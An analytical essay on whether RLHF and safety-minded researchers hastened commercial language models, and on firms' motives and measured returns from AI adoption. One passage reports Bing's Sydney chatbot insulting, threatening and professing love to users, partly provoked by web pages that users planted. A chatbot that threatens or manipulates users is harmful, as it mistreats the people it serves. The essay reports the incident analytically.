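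They still disagreed about how much sooner the extra investment would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do most of the work people do. Christiano estimated that 2% to 5% more investment would bring AGI one or two weeks closer, or less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. He thought that skipping the ChatGPT release altogether would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. Habryka put the acceleration closer to 8 to 16 weeks. He thought this money would go towards AGI more directly than most AI spending did, making each dollar count three to five times as much, and he saw some chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies far worse.

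These numbers are for ChatGPT, and RLHF's share is smaller. Habryka estimated that RLHF produced at least half the effect, which would be at least four to eight weeks. Christiano later guessed that all his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

### What ChatGPT did to investment

Habryka's $10 billion is small compared with later AI investment, so it is compatible with Christiano's view that the effect was modest. By 2025, investment was more than $600 billion a year, or about $11.5 billion a week, according to one estimate in the same debate. If ChatGPT brought the whole boom forward by one week, investors had by then spent about $11.5 billion more than they otherwise would have.

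The journalist Karen Hao's book on OpenAI describes how other companies treated large language models before and after ChatGPT. After GPT-3 appeared in 2020, Jeff Dean, then head of Google's research division, urged colleagues to pool their computing power and train one giant model. Google's leaders didn't adopt the idea until ChatGPT frightened them. Researchers at Meta asked for similar resources but got little interest. Chinese companies treated large language models as one research project among many, and their investors began paying for very large models only after ChatGPT had shown that such models could make money.

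ChatGPT affected investment on a large scale. But these companies reacted to its popularity, and their reaction doesn't show whether RLHF or the free chat window made it popular. Without ChatGPT, they might have reacted to the next impressive release instead. Christiano expected the gap between language models' abilities and people's perception of them to close by the release of GPT-4, which came only fifteen weeks after ChatGPT. This limits how much the ChatGPT release mattered, as long as OpenAI still exists in the imagined world.

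Both men were also estimating the arrival of AGI, not the date on which a firm could first buy a usable support agent.

### Two versions of GPT-3.5

The closest thing to an experiment is a pair of models that OpenAI sold to programmers in 2022. OpenAI trained both from the same base model, GPT-3.5, using supervised fine-tuning for text-davinci-002 and a reward model and PPO for text-davinci-003. Christiano had seen comparisons suggesting that 003 was a real but modest improvement. One participant in the thread, who had worked with OpenAI's models most days for a year, agreed that the improvement from 002 to 003 was hard to see and that the big jump had come earlier, between the original GPT-3 and 002. GPT-3 is a weaker base model, so that jump combines better pretraining with supervised fine-tuning. Another participant had found 002 unimpressive as a conversation partner in small tests, but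 found ChatGPT much better on the day it was released.

The comparison favours Christiano, with two reservations. The first is that OpenAI used human feedback to train 002. It trained the model partly on the model's own outputs that reviewers had rated highest, which some people in the thread would count as a simple form of reinforcement learning. A developer with no interest in human ratings might have produced a worse model than 002.

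The other is that the comparisons measured ordinary use. A company that offers a model to the public also has to worry about customers who try to make it say something vile, and two models with similar average scores can respond very differently to them. One participant guessed that RLHF adds little to a model's good answers and does more to prevent bad ones. Preventing bad answers hardly matters to a writer who generates five drafts and keeps the best, but it may be the main concern for a telephone company whose model answers customers unsupervised.

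Programmers could use 002 from about March 2022, but it didn't set off a boom, while ChatGPT set one off within days. Christiano's side takes this as proof that the chat window made the difference. But 002 lacked RLHF as well as the chat window, and 003 came out only a few days before ChatGPT, too late to show whether it would have become popular on its own. The sales history therefore can't show whether the chat window or RLHF made the difference.

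### Who else was working on it

Habryka's best evidence was that no other laboratory working on more capable AI had built its own RLHF system, except Anthropic, which had many of the same staff as the old OpenAI team. If RLHF was obviously coming, somebody else should have been working on it. Habryka recalled safety researchers arguing before ChatGPT that a lack of RLHF couldn't be what was holding back sales, because if it were, commercially minded people would already be doing RLHF. ChatGPT's success makes that argument look weak.

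DeepMind was an exception. It described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback, in September 2022. But Irving had moved there from OpenAI, so Sparrow is poor evidence of independent discovery. As late as the spring of 2023, few companies used RLHF besides OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, the three suppliers with some claim to be safety-motivated.

Christiano replied that his team had done the work before it was worth much money, and that others would have done it once it was. He gave the example of John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist whose team built ChatGPT. Habryka objected that Schulman was also worried about safety, and might not have done the work if someone had argued forcefully that RLHF would speed up commercialisation. Schulman's example is therefore weak evidence about what would have happened without safety-motivated researchers.

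The timing is also weaker evidence than Habryka suggested. He argued that a year and a half had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT without anyone else doing this. The gap was closer to two and a half years, which seems to help his case, but GPT-3 may have been too weak to make a popular chatbot however anyone trained it. The stronger GPT-3.5 had been available for only about eight months before ChatGPT. It is not very surprising that no rival appeared in that time, especially since most companies had no comparable base model to train.

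Other groups had related ideas. Ouyang and colleagues list earlier projects that used human feedback as a reward in translation, dialogue and story writing, some of which predate OpenAI's work on language models. In 2021 two groups published FLAN and T0, models that had learned to follow instructions through supervised fine-tuning on collections of standard language tasks. So instruction-following was already being developed outside OpenAI and without RLHF.

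An experiment by Ouyang and colleagues gives some idea of how well those models would have sold. They trained GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 collections and tested the resulting models on prompts from OpenAI's customers. Both did slightly worse than GPT-3 with OpenAI's own supervised fine-tuning, and far worse than InstructGPT. The public collections leaned towards tasks with answers that are easy to mark, such as classification. OpenAI's customers mostly wanted writing and ideas, which made up 57% of the prompts in one of its datasets, while classification and question answering made up under 19%. The FLAN and T0 models fell short mainly because they were trained on the wrong tasks, and any company with paying customers could have corrected that by looking at its customers' prompts. This supports Christiano's view, but it doesn't explain the further gain from RLHF.

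### Bing's chatbot

In February 2023, after most of the exchange, Microsoft added a chatbot, known internally as Sydney, to its search engine, Bing. In long conversations it insulted users, threatened some of them and told a reporter that it loved him, and Microsoft soon limited how long a conversation could run. Habryka returned to the thread and cited this as new evidence. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, had guessed that Microsoft had trained Sydney on example conversations without RLHF. Habryka argued that, if the guess was right, Sydney showed what the next best method after RLHF produced, and that the result was "economically unviable".

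Bing would be excellent evidence if Microsoft's training method were confirmed, but Habryka was relying on an outsider's guess about it. Even if the guess was right, Bing's chatbot, Sydney, may have been a bad example of supervised fine-tuning. One participant noted that Sydney repeated itself heavily, while OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, although they were also trained without RLHF. Sydney could also search the web, and users planted pages there to provoke it. Habryka offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix Sydney with supervised training alone, its failures would remain much worse than ChatGPT's.

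"Unviable" was too strong a word in any case, because Microsoft kept the Bing chatbot running with shorter conversations and later sold its successors to offices under the name Copilot. Bing shows that a large company would release a badly behaved model when hurried, and then spend money to make it behave. This is consistent with commercial pressure producing something like RLHF a little late, after a bad release has embarrassed the company.

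### What other developers did next

Companies with no attachment to RLHF adopted it even though it costs more than supervised fine-tuning alone, which suggests that supervised fine-tuning was not nearly as good. Meta, which is not usually counted as safety-motivated, released Llama 2 in July 2023 with chat versions trained by RLHF on more than a million human comparisons. Its researchers wrote that many of them had at first preferred supervised examples, but that reinforcement learning had proved highly effective, partly because it was cheap and quick for the improvement it gave. Chinese developers took up similar methods. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) calls RLHF the predominant approach to making language models do what people intend, and *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning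 as the usual next stage in industry after fine-tuning.

Meta's experience counts against Christiano's claim that the two methods were nearly equal and in favour of his claim that others would have done it. Meta released Llama 2 eight months after ChatGPT came out. But it was copying RLHF, with OpenAI's published recipe and a famous example of its success, and would have needed longer to invent the method itself.

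According to the RLHF Book, supervised fine-tuning teaches a model the question-and-answer format and the basics of following instructions. Training on preferences then mostly improves style and judgement, with a smaller gain in ability. OpenAI similarly found that GPT-4's average score on a set of exams hardly changed after RLHF. In the months after ChatGPT's release, many papers reported that a modest number of good examples could produce nearly the same result. According to the book, those shortcuts did well on narrow tests but did not hold up, and developers who want the best performance have repeatedly found that they need preference training. The book's author trains models this way professionally and may be inclined to think it important, but Meta had no such reason to favour it.

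Some of the advantage may not come from human preferences. *RLSR* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning beat supervised fine-tuning at following instructions even when the reward came from example answers instead of human ratings. Developers have also found simpler methods, such as training directly on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) reports that a model can learn much more from each human choice. A company starting late would therefore have had several ways to produce a well-behaved model, most of them cheaper than OpenAI's.

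RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows pretraining. The newest part is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer is correct. This suits some office work, such as matching invoices to orders, because software can check the result, but it helps less with deciding how to tell a customer that the company has refused a refund.

Christiano seems to have been right that supervised fine-tuning on good data would have produced something businesses could use, though he seems to have overestimated how close it would come to RLHF in quality. An assistant for clerks who read each draft before sending it could have gone on sale without RLHF. Firms would have had more reason to hesitate over an agent that talks to customers unsupervised, because a rare terrible answer can do so much damage. Without RLHF, customer-facing agents might have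 arrived months later, but language models would probably still have reached offices.

### The charge of moderate accelerationism

Christiano thought the safety community's role in creating large language models was a better argument against it than its work on RLHF. A long essay on an effective altruism forum made that argument in 2025. It called Anthropic's early researchers "moderate accelerationists", by which it meant people who sped up AI while giving flawed reasons why this would make it safer. Much of the essay is about lobbying and military contracts, but its opening argument is relevant to whether businesses would have had language models to buy.

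The essay, drawing on Hao's book, says that Amodei wanted to try human feedback on something more realistic than simulated robots, so he joined forces with Alec Radford, who had built the first GPT. Their teams trained GPT-2. In April 2019 OpenAI researchers showed an improved GPT-2 to Bill Gates, the last sceptic among the Microsoft figures considering an investment, and persuaded him just enough for the deal to go ahead. Microsoft invested $1 billion and built OpenAI a supercomputer with ten thousand chips. Amodei insisted on using all of them at once for GPT-3, when a few dozen chips counted as a large project and some colleagues wanted to proceed more gradually.

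The essay's author guesses that without OpenAI, a product like ChatGPT would have arrived at least a few years later. The main evidence is how little Google, Meta and the Chinese companies were willing to spend before ChatGPT, even after GPT-3 came out. This is stronger evidence than anything in the argument over RLHF, because a rival could copy a training method in months, but someone first had to spend enormous sums on a model with no proven market, and the companies best able to do so had declined.

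The author also accuses Anthropic of competing on capabilities after its founding. In 2023, Anthropic offered a model that could read about 75,000 words at once, several times ChatGPT's limit, and in October 2024 it was the first to release an agent that operated a computer by itself. Both are useful in an office, where a contract or policy manual can be very long and a program can use much of the old software only through its on-screen interface. The author concedes that neither was a major advance on what others had.

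The essay somewhat undermines its own case on RLHF. It credits the method with making GPT commercial, but then says that whichever company came first would probably have trained its models to behave in many of the same ways, because customers and regulators would have demanded it. It gives Microsoft's repairs to Bing as the example. Critics of the essay's view of RLHF go further, pointing out that several groups were working on instruction tuning at the same time as OpenAI, and that turning a strong base model into a chatbot never depended on RLHF.

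Some replies accept that safety-motivated researchers sped up development but defend the acceleration. One commenter agreed that GPT-3 had clearly sped things up and thought that the sooner it came out, the better. The commenter expected a later start to end in the same sudden catch-up on cheap computing as the quiet scenario, with less time to study weaker systems first. The essay's author answered that the boom led chipmakers to expand production, so starting early also made computing more plentiful.

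One of Anthropic's first investors answered more directly, arguing that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money and that in most scenarios without its early backers, Anthropic would have taken venture capital from the start. This is convincing about Anthropic in 2021, when GPT-3 already existed and investors could see what they were paying for, but it explains much less about who would have paid for GPT-3.

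The essay's weakest point is its choice of people. It acknowledges writing as though Amodei and others from the safety community had developed GPT alone, but Radford started the project, Ilya Sutskever officially directed the scaling and had long believed in it, and Sam Altman wanted the biggest model OpenAI could afford. If Amodei's circle had refused to take part, OpenAI might have trained a smaller GPT-3, or the same one a year later. The few years' difference that the essay claims is plausible only if OpenAI as a whole had never existed. In that case, whether safety-motivated developers deserve the credit depends on whether OpenAI was one.

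## The view that fear of rivals and pressure from sellers drive adoption more than savings do

A third view is that firms adopt AI before they have good evidence that it pays, because they believe their rivals are adopting it, their investors ask about it, and software companies keep selling it to them. This casts doubt on the assumption behind the previous two views, that firms buy language models because the models help them.

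Companies are spending a lot on AI without proof that it benefits them. Most firms in the four-country survey of executives used AI, but few of the executives had seen any effect on productivity. In a survey of 1,303 people at organisations with revenue of at least $50 million, the research company Gartner (2026) found that 85% of the leaders of business functions planned to spend more on AI in 2026, although about 11% of organisations didn't know what their function had spent on it in 2025. In S&P Global's *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025), an IT employee at a manufacturer describes "constantly pushing the brakes" on AI goals that senior executives hand down. The IT staff couldn't see benefits that outweighed the cost of integration, or any advantage over the free version of ChatGPT.

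Fear of rivals can make a product spread much faster once a few well-known firms have it, but it can't start a market, because the first bank to buy a support agent isn't copying other banks. If this view is right, the date of the first famous product matters a great deal, and OpenAI is more responsible for the timing than the demand view implies. After that date, any one supplier becomes easier to replace, since a firm that buys out of fear won't be choosy about whose model it gets.

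### What managers say pushed them

According to Tech.co's *Study* (2025), 58% of businesses using AI started because of pressure from competitors, 41% because of pressure from investors, and 30% because of pressure from stakeholders. Tech.co, a technology website, surveyed more than 1,000 senior executives and managers at companies with more than ten employees.

The headline overstates the survey's findings. Tech.co asked where the pressure to implement AI was coming from, which assumes that there was pressure. A manager who bought a model to clear a backlog of invoices, and who had also noticed a competitor's chatbot, could truthfully answer "competitors". Saving money isn't among the answers Tech.co reports. The three percentages add up to 129, so respondents could evidently choose more than one answer, and the answers overlap because investors are also stakeholders.

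The article doesn't explain how Tech.co found its respondents either. This matters because people can pose as executives to get paid for answering. Yotzov and colleagues cite research suggesting that impostors could make up more than 80% of respondents to paid online surveys aimed at narrow groups. Their US and British teams recruited executives by telephone and didn't pay them.

Other support for the third view comes from companies with something to sell. Bathgate reported in *Microsoft says fear of falling behind is driving an AI arms race* that Microsoft has attributed record adoption in Britain to that fear. Microsoft sells AI tools, and its explanation may well encourage managers to buy them. Katrina Pilcher of Altis Consulting told IT Brief Australia that too many businesses buy tools because competitors have them or because they feel they should be "doing AI". Pilcher's firm sells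 technology advice, so it benefits if people think businesses choose badly on their own.

*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports the best academic survey to compare with Tech.co's. Nearly 750 senior financial executives in the United States answered it between November 2025 and January 2026. Most belong to a panel that Duke University and two Federal Reserve banks have surveyed for years. Executives whose firms had invested in AI rated nine possible motives from 0 (not a motive) to 4 (extremely important). Improving production efficiency came first at 2.9, followed by labour productivity and better decision-making, both at 2.7. Reducing labour costs scored only 2.0, although large firms rated it higher (2.3) than small ones (1.9).

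The executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues couldn't choose pressure from rivals, because the nine motives listed were all business purposes. Tech.co's survey did find pressure, but pressure was the only motive it asked about. Even if Baslandze and colleagues had listed it, few finance chiefs would tell a Federal Reserve bank that they had bought software out of fear.

British official figures support the same conclusion as the American ones. The law firm CMS, summarising data from the Office for National Statistics, reports that 60% of firms using AI did so mainly to improve their operations. In the British government's *AI Adoption Research*, firms that had not adopted AI most often said they had found no need for it or lacked the skills. Fewer firms would say they had no need for AI if fear of rivals were overwhelming.

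Investors gave managers an early reason to look interested in AI. Yotzov and colleagues cite an estimate that firms whose staff did work more exposed to AI gained about 5% in value in the two weeks after ChatGPT's release. No firm could have saved much money with ChatGPT by then, though investors may have been right about savings to come. The pressure has since changed. Technology leaders in a survey covered by Channel Dive said they were under more pressure to back projects supported by data, and most expected only projects that paid for themselves to survive 2026.

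Small budgets may explain more of the early adoption than fear of rivals does. In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, median AI spending was about $2,000 in 2025, counting firms that spent nothing, and the median expected for 2026 was $35,000. Median revenue was $46 million. A manager doesn't need proof of savings or fear of a rival to try something that costs less than a tenth of a percent of revenue.

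### Two insurers and a cheaper way to handle claims

Competition can push firms into adopting a technology that leaves none of them richer. Suppose two insurers compete for the same customers and each earns $8 million a year. A language model would make claims cheaper to process. If only one insurer adopts it, that insurer can lower its prices, win some of its rival's customers and still keep part of the saving. It then earns $10 million and its rival earns $6 million. If both adopt it, they undercut each other until customers have received the whole saving, and each insurer earns $8 million again.

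| | Insurer B does not adopt | Insurer B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **Insurer A does not adopt** | A earns 8, B earns 8 | A earns 6, B earns 10 |
| **Insurer A adopts** | A earns 10, B earns 6 | A earns 8, B earns 8 |

Insurer A earns more by adopting, whether or not insurer B does. Adopting raises A's profit from 8 to 10 if B holds back, and from 6 to 8 if B adopts. The same is true for B, so both adopt. Each ends up with the same profit of 8 it had before, while their customers pay less.

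The seller can make the insurers worse off than that. Suppose it charges each of them 1.5 for the model. A lone adopter then earns 8.5, still more than the 8 it would earn if neither adopted. If both adopt, each earns 6.5, still more than the 6 that either would earn by giving up the model. Both therefore buy it, although each would earn more if the model did not exist. The seller could raise its fee to almost 2 and both would still buy.

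This reasoning fails if the model saves nothing and attracts no customers. A lone adopter has no saving to pass on, so it can't lower its prices without losing money, and its rival still earns 8. With a fee of 1, the adopter earns 7 instead of 8, whether or not the other insurer adopts. An insurer that buys the model anyway, because its rival did, is copying a mistake. It can cancel the model, save the fee and lose nothing, because real competition punishes a firm only for cancelling a useful tool.

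A tool can also help one firm against another without saving anything overall. If a model writes more persuasive sales emails, a firm that adopts it alone may win orders from its rival, but if both adopt it, the effects cancel out. The profits could be the same as in the table, but customers would get more email instead of lower prices. American firms use AI most often in sales and marketing, so some of their adoption could be of this kind.

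When both insurers in the example adopt the model, it works as advertised, but neither reports extra profit. Unchanged profits in the surveys are therefore weak evidence that AI saves nothing, at least in industries where firms compete hard on price.

### How sellers add to the pressure

S&P Global found that in 2024 software companies were spreading the message that AI divided organisations into "haves" and "have-nots". Senior executives wanted to be among the haves, and they provided the budgets. Firms then adopted generative AI faster than they had planned. In late 2023, 47% of organisations investing in AI expected to be using generative AI a year later, and 60% were.

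Part of that speed came from sellers adding AI to software that firms already had, so customers didn't have to choose a supplier. In January 2025 Google put its Gemini models into its standard office package, Workspace. One common plan had cost $12 a month per user, or $32 with Gemini, and now cost $14 with Gemini included. Customers who had never wanted the AI features got them anyway and paid the extra $2, so a firm can become an adopter without anyone there deciding to adopt.

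Sellers have also offered their products for almost nothing. In August 2025 OpenAI offered the business version of ChatGPT to American federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year. Anthropic, despite its concern about AI risk, matched the price within a week, and Google then offered its product for 47 cents. The customers were government agencies, but the aim is common in business software, where sellers get people used to a product and then charge the normal price at renewal.

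Sellers can offer discounts like these because investors cover the losses. If a seller charges 60 cents for an answer that costs it $1 to compute, its investors are paying 40 cents towards the customer's work. Sellers are especially likely to lose money on fixed monthly fees, since a heavy user costs more to serve but pays the same. Sam Altman said in January 2025 that OpenAI was losing money on its $200-a-month plan because people used it more than expected. A developer selling by the token can more easily cover its running costs, but may still lose money overall because it is also training the next model.

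If investors lost patience, some customers would stop using AI for tasks barely worth doing with it at today's prices. A widespread drop in use seems unlikely, because a developer short of money could cut its spending on training before raising prices. Open-weight models also limit how far prices could rise, because any company with the right chips can run one and sell access. Investors' money has probably sped up adoption more than it has created adoption that would disappear without it.

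Many customers already notice what AI costs them. *The state of AI in 2026*, the annual survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), reports that one in five respondents said operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. Michael Chui, who co-wrote it, adds that the price of a token has fallen but the number of tokens firms use has risen even faster.

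Buyers are also harder to persuade than the third view suggests. *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), draws on interviews with people at 52 organisations. Procurement managers said they got dozens of pitches a day and ignored most of them. One head of procurement preferred to wait until the company's existing outsourcing partner added AI. A chief information officer had seen dozens of demonstrations that year, found one or two useful and called the rest "wrappers or science projects". Sellers seem to have most influence when they already supply the firm. This favours Microsoft and Google over new companies, although Microsoft built its Copilot assistant on OpenAI's models.

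The interviews also showed demand that did not come from sales pressure. Only 40% of the companies had bought an official subscription to a language model, but workers at more than 90% of them regularly used personal accounts for their jobs. A clerk who spends $20 a month of their own money on an account presumably finds it useful. One corporate lawyer kept going back to ChatGPT for drafting even though the lawyer's firm had spent $50,000 on a contract-analysis tool.

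Some critics say that sellers exaggerate what their models can automate. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) object to OpenAI comparing its models to experts with doctorates, and to Anthropic's estimate that models could in theory do around 90% of the work in finance, management, law and administration. They gave OpenAI's Codex 5.2 the instructions from a 2016 statistics competition and had it write 20 programs, each to analyse the same 7,700 data sets. Three programs wouldn't run. Eight did about as well as the middle-ranked human teams, none matched the best, and two were wrong by an average of more than 100 billion standard deviations.

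The point about averages is a good one. A seller can advertise how often a model matches a person, but a firm also needs to know how bad the failures are. Anyone who glanced at the two worst results would throw them out, so the programs that were only moderately wrong would be more dangerous in an accounts department. Still, this was one model, which OpenAI has since surpassed, doing specialist statistics, so the result is weak evidence of whether a model can sort invoices.

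### What firms say they have gained

Firms' own estimates of their gains are small, but they depend heavily on the question asked. Yotzov and colleagues asked how AI had changed the volume of sales per employee over three years. They counted a small change as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%, and found an average gain of 0.29%. Since 89% of executives reported no change, the average among the rest was about 2.6%. Executives expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three years, with those in the United States expecting 2.3%.

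Baslandze and colleagues got a much higher figure from American finance chiefs, who said that AI had raised output per worker by 1.8% in 2025. The researchers then calculated productivity another way, by taking the same executives' estimate of AI's effect on revenue and subtracting its effect on employment. This gave a gain of only 0.6%, and at three-quarters of the firms it was zero or less.

The lower figure is safer to use for money that has come in. Executives who report higher productivity may be thinking of faster decisions and better service, which don't necessarily bring in revenue the same year. But revenue is also an imperfect measure. If competition forces a firm to pass its savings on to customers, its revenue per worker can stay flat while each worker handles more cases.

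McKinsey's May and June 2026 survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries shows AI use growing faster than the profit from it. At organisations with revenue above $1 billion, 40% of respondents said they were scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations, the figure stayed at 22%. But only 37% of all respondents said that AI had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier, and 6% both attributed at least 5% of profit to AI and described its value as significant.

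Eighty percent of the people in that survey said AI had made them personally more productive, but profits can still be flat when that is true. If a model saves a purchasing clerk half an hour a day, and the firm neither shortens the clerk's hours nor gives them more orders to process, the clerk's day gets easier but the firm makes no money from the model it pays for. People are also poor judges of how much time a tool saves them.

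These results fit the third view fairly well, since the share of large organisations scaling agents grew by about half while the share of all respondents reporting a profit from AI stayed flat. But the profit figure covers organisations of every size, so we can't tell from it whether the large ones gained anything from their agents. Respondents often reported lower costs within particular functions, most commonly supply chain management, service operations and manufacturing, and such savings can easily be too small to notice in the accounts of a company with billions in revenue.

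### The 95% and the 42%

Two statistics from 2025 did much to persuade people that corporate AI was failing: 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI, and 42% of companies had abandoned most of their AI initiatives. Both figures come from real research, but they are weaker evidence of failure than they appear.

The 95% figure comes from Challapally and colleagues. Besides their 52 interviews, they surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. They found 60% of organisations had looked into AI tools built for a particular task, 20% had piloted one, and 5%, a quarter of those that ran a pilot, had successfully put one to use. The other 95% therefore includes the 40% of organisations that never looked at such a tool and the 40% that looked but didn't try one.

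The same chart also covers general-purpose models such as ChatGPT, which 80% of organisations had investigated, 50% had piloted and 40% had put to use, so four out of five pilots led to regular use. The claim that 95% of organisations got nothing excludes these figures, on the grounds that general tools mostly help individuals and don't show up in profits.

The definition of success is also strict and somewhat inconsistent. In one place, a tool counted as successful if users or executives said it had caused a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. In another, it had to be deployed beyond the pilot with measurable targets. The researchers assessed returns six months after the pilot and admit that this may be too soon. Under the first definition, a tool that staff use every day for a modest benefit would fail, even though one that greatly raised productivity without affecting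 profit would succeed. It is therefore hard to see why the other 95% were described as organisations with "zero return".

The sample is too small to give a precise figure. The report calls its percentages "directionally accurate" and bases them on what individuals said in interviews. If the 5% refers to the 52 organisations, it means two or three of them. Even in a random sample, three successes out of 52 would be consistent with a true rate of about 2% to 16%. This sample was not random, because it included only organisations that had agreed to talk about their AI projects.

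Project NANDA also had a stake in the conclusion. It develops infrastructure for AI agents, and the report attributes most failures to tools that don't remember or learn, recommends agents that do, and names NANDA among the systems that will make them possible. The report also warns buyers that their time to act is running out, which is the sort of message that supporters of the third view criticize. People who distrust sellers' claims have still used the number. Perrett and colleagues repeat it as a finding that 95% of pilot programmes produced no return.

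The report's evidence on routine work is more encouraging than its headline. Some organisations saved $2 million to $10 million a year by ending contracts with outside firms for customer service and document processing. But when the researchers asked executives to divide an imaginary $100 of AI spending, they put most of it into sales and marketing (about 50% in some parts of the report and about 70% in another). A procurement executive at a drug company said it was hard to justify a tool to the chief executive if it didn't directly raise revenue or cut measurable costs. This supports the third view better than the 95% figure does, because it suggests that firms favour projects that look good to a board over duller ones that may pay more.

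The 42% figure has a sounder basis, but it has been misdated because the survey behind it had "2025" in its title. S&P Global surveyed 1,006 people between 21 October and 25 November 2024. *Generative AI experiences rapid adoption, but with mixed outcomes* (Johnston, 2025), by an S&P Global analyst, published the result on 13 January 2025 and described the respondents as mid-level and senior professionals in North America and Europe. In June, *‘AI fatigue’ is settling in as companies’ proofs of concept increasingly fail* (Lazzaro, 2025), published in *Fortune*, reported that the share had risen from 17% in 2024 to 42% "so far this year". The two figures describe late 2023 and late 2024, before most firms had tried an agent.

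S&P Global asked respondents to estimate what percentage of their organisation's proof-of-concept AI projects, including those that didn't use language models, it had abandoned before production. A company that tested ten ideas, dropped six and put four into use would count among the 42%, while a company that tested one idea and kept it would not, even though it uses much less AI. On average, organisations scrapped 46% of these projects. In the same survey, 74% of organisations saw some benefit for managing costs, though 46% of those using generative AI saw no strong benefit for any of their goals.

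Dropping most pilots can be sensible. Suppose a pilot costs $50,000 and a tool that works is worth $300,000. Pilots are then worth running if more than one in six succeeds. At the one-in-four rate in the MIT interviews, a firm would gain an average of $25,000 per pilot, even though three-quarters of them would fail.

The jump from 17% to 42% in one year still needs explaining, since S&P Global ran both surveys. Johnston thinks firms were rushing, which would support the third view. Organisations with more failures did weigh fewer considerations when choosing projects (4.2 on average, against 4.9). But failure rates did not appear to depend on whether an organisation considered speed of delivery, which weakens that explanation. Firms may also have started many more speculative projects in 2024 because language models had made them cheap to try. *Agentic AI Use Cases* (Hanselman and Johnston,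 January 2026) discusses the next edition of the survey, in which respondents thought most projects were delivering value but had trouble measuring the return, and many projects were stuck in limited use.

### Gains that wait for reorganisation

Economists have long answered disappointing early results by arguing that a new technology pays off only after firms rearrange their work around it. When factories first bought electric motors, many used one large motor to turn the same shafts and belts that steam engines had turned, and they gained little. The big gains came decades later, after factories gave each machine its own motor and laid out the floor to suit the flow of work. Computers followed a similar path. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, but American productivity growth picked up in the 1990s.

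An office could easily repeat the early factories' mistake. If a model drafts replies in seconds but each one waits two days for a supervisor's approval, the customer will hardly notice the faster drafting. To get the full benefit, the office has to decide which replies can go out unchecked, who handles the rest and what the supervisor should do instead.

Some evidence from 2026 supports this reply. In McKinsey's survey, nearly three-quarters of the 92 respondents whose organisations gained most from AI said they had fundamentally redesigned their workflows, compared with a quarter of the other 1,429. A year earlier, the figure for the top group was 55%. *Designing Generative AI Deployments for Success* (Zaki, Zhao and Upadhyay, 2026) also concludes that structural decisions made before deployment matter more than the choice of model. However, McKinsey sells advice on reorganising, and the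 technology services company HCLTech was a partner in the second study.

McKinsey's figures imply that roughly 420 respondents worked at organisations that had redesigned their workflows, and that only about 67 of those, or one in six, were in the top group. Among respondents at organisations that had not, the rate was about one in fifty. Organisations that redesigned their workflows were much more likely to be in the top group, but most of them have not seen large gains. Early success may also explain part of the link, since a firm whose first AI project makes money will find it easier to pay for a reorganisation.

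Baslandze and colleagues offer more direct support for a delay. Executives perceived a 1.8% gain in output per worker in 2025, and their revenue and employment forecasts imply another 1.8% gain for 2026. The two figures are close in all four sectors the researchers compared. The researchers suggest that the improvements of 2025 may turn into sales a year later. If so, the wait would be much shorter than the one factories had with electricity, and many firms would have been right to adopt before the results showed up in their accounts.

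The 2026 figure is a forecast and may be too high. The executives on this panel have predicted their firms' total sales quite accurately, but forecasts about AI have a worse record. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce over the following year, and in 2026 only 14% said that it had. If the executives overestimated the revenue gain by as much, the gain for 2026 would be well under 1.8%.

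## When a language model saves a firm money

Executives' estimates of what they have gained from AI combine thousands of tasks, some that a language model does well and some that it does badly. For a single task, a manager can work out beforehand whether a model is likely to save money, using a formula from *From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026). Apart from fees and set-up costs, the formula's only inputs are how often the model is right, how long a person spends on a right answer, and how much extra time a wrong answer wastes.

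### The break-even accuracy

Suppose a job takes a person one unit of time without the model. If the model gives a right answer, the job still takes a fraction *s* of that time, because someone has to make the request and check the result. If *s* is 0.4, a ten-minute job takes four minutes. A wrong answer is useless, so the person has to do the whole job by hand, which is called rework, and has also lost some time, *r*, on the failed attempt. Casoria and colleagues assume that the person notices every wrong answer.

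If the model is right with probability *a*, the expected time per job is

*a·s* + (1 − *a*)(1 + *r*).

Subtracting this from 1 gives the time saved, *a*(1 + *r* − *s*) − *r*, which is positive when

*a* > *r*/(1 + *r* − *s*).

With *s* at 0.4 and *r* at 0.2, the firm breaks even if the model is right 25% of the time. Each right answer saves 0.6 of a job and each wrong one wastes 0.2, so one success offsets three failures. If checking is slow and *s* is 0.9, a right answer saves only 0.1, so the firm needs two successes to offset each failure, and the break-even accuracy rises to 67%.

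This helps explain why firms could want cheaper office work for decades without buying language models to do it. GPT-3 invented information 41% of the time on tasks such as summarising, so it was right at most 59% of the time. That is enough if checking is quick, but not if checking takes nearly as long as the job. InstructGPT invented information 21% of the time, so it could have been right up to 79% of the time, which would be enough for both kinds of task. Human feedback may therefore have made a model worth buying for work that is slow to check.

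### A hundred thousand tickets

A hypothetical support department handles 100,000 tickets a year, each of which takes ten minutes and costs $5 in labour. It buys a model that is right 80% of the time, with *s* = 0.4 and *r* = 0.2. The expected time per ticket falls to 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.56 of the original, which saves $2.20 in labour. If the model costs $0.05 per ticket, the net saving is $2.15 per ticket, or 43% of the labour cost.

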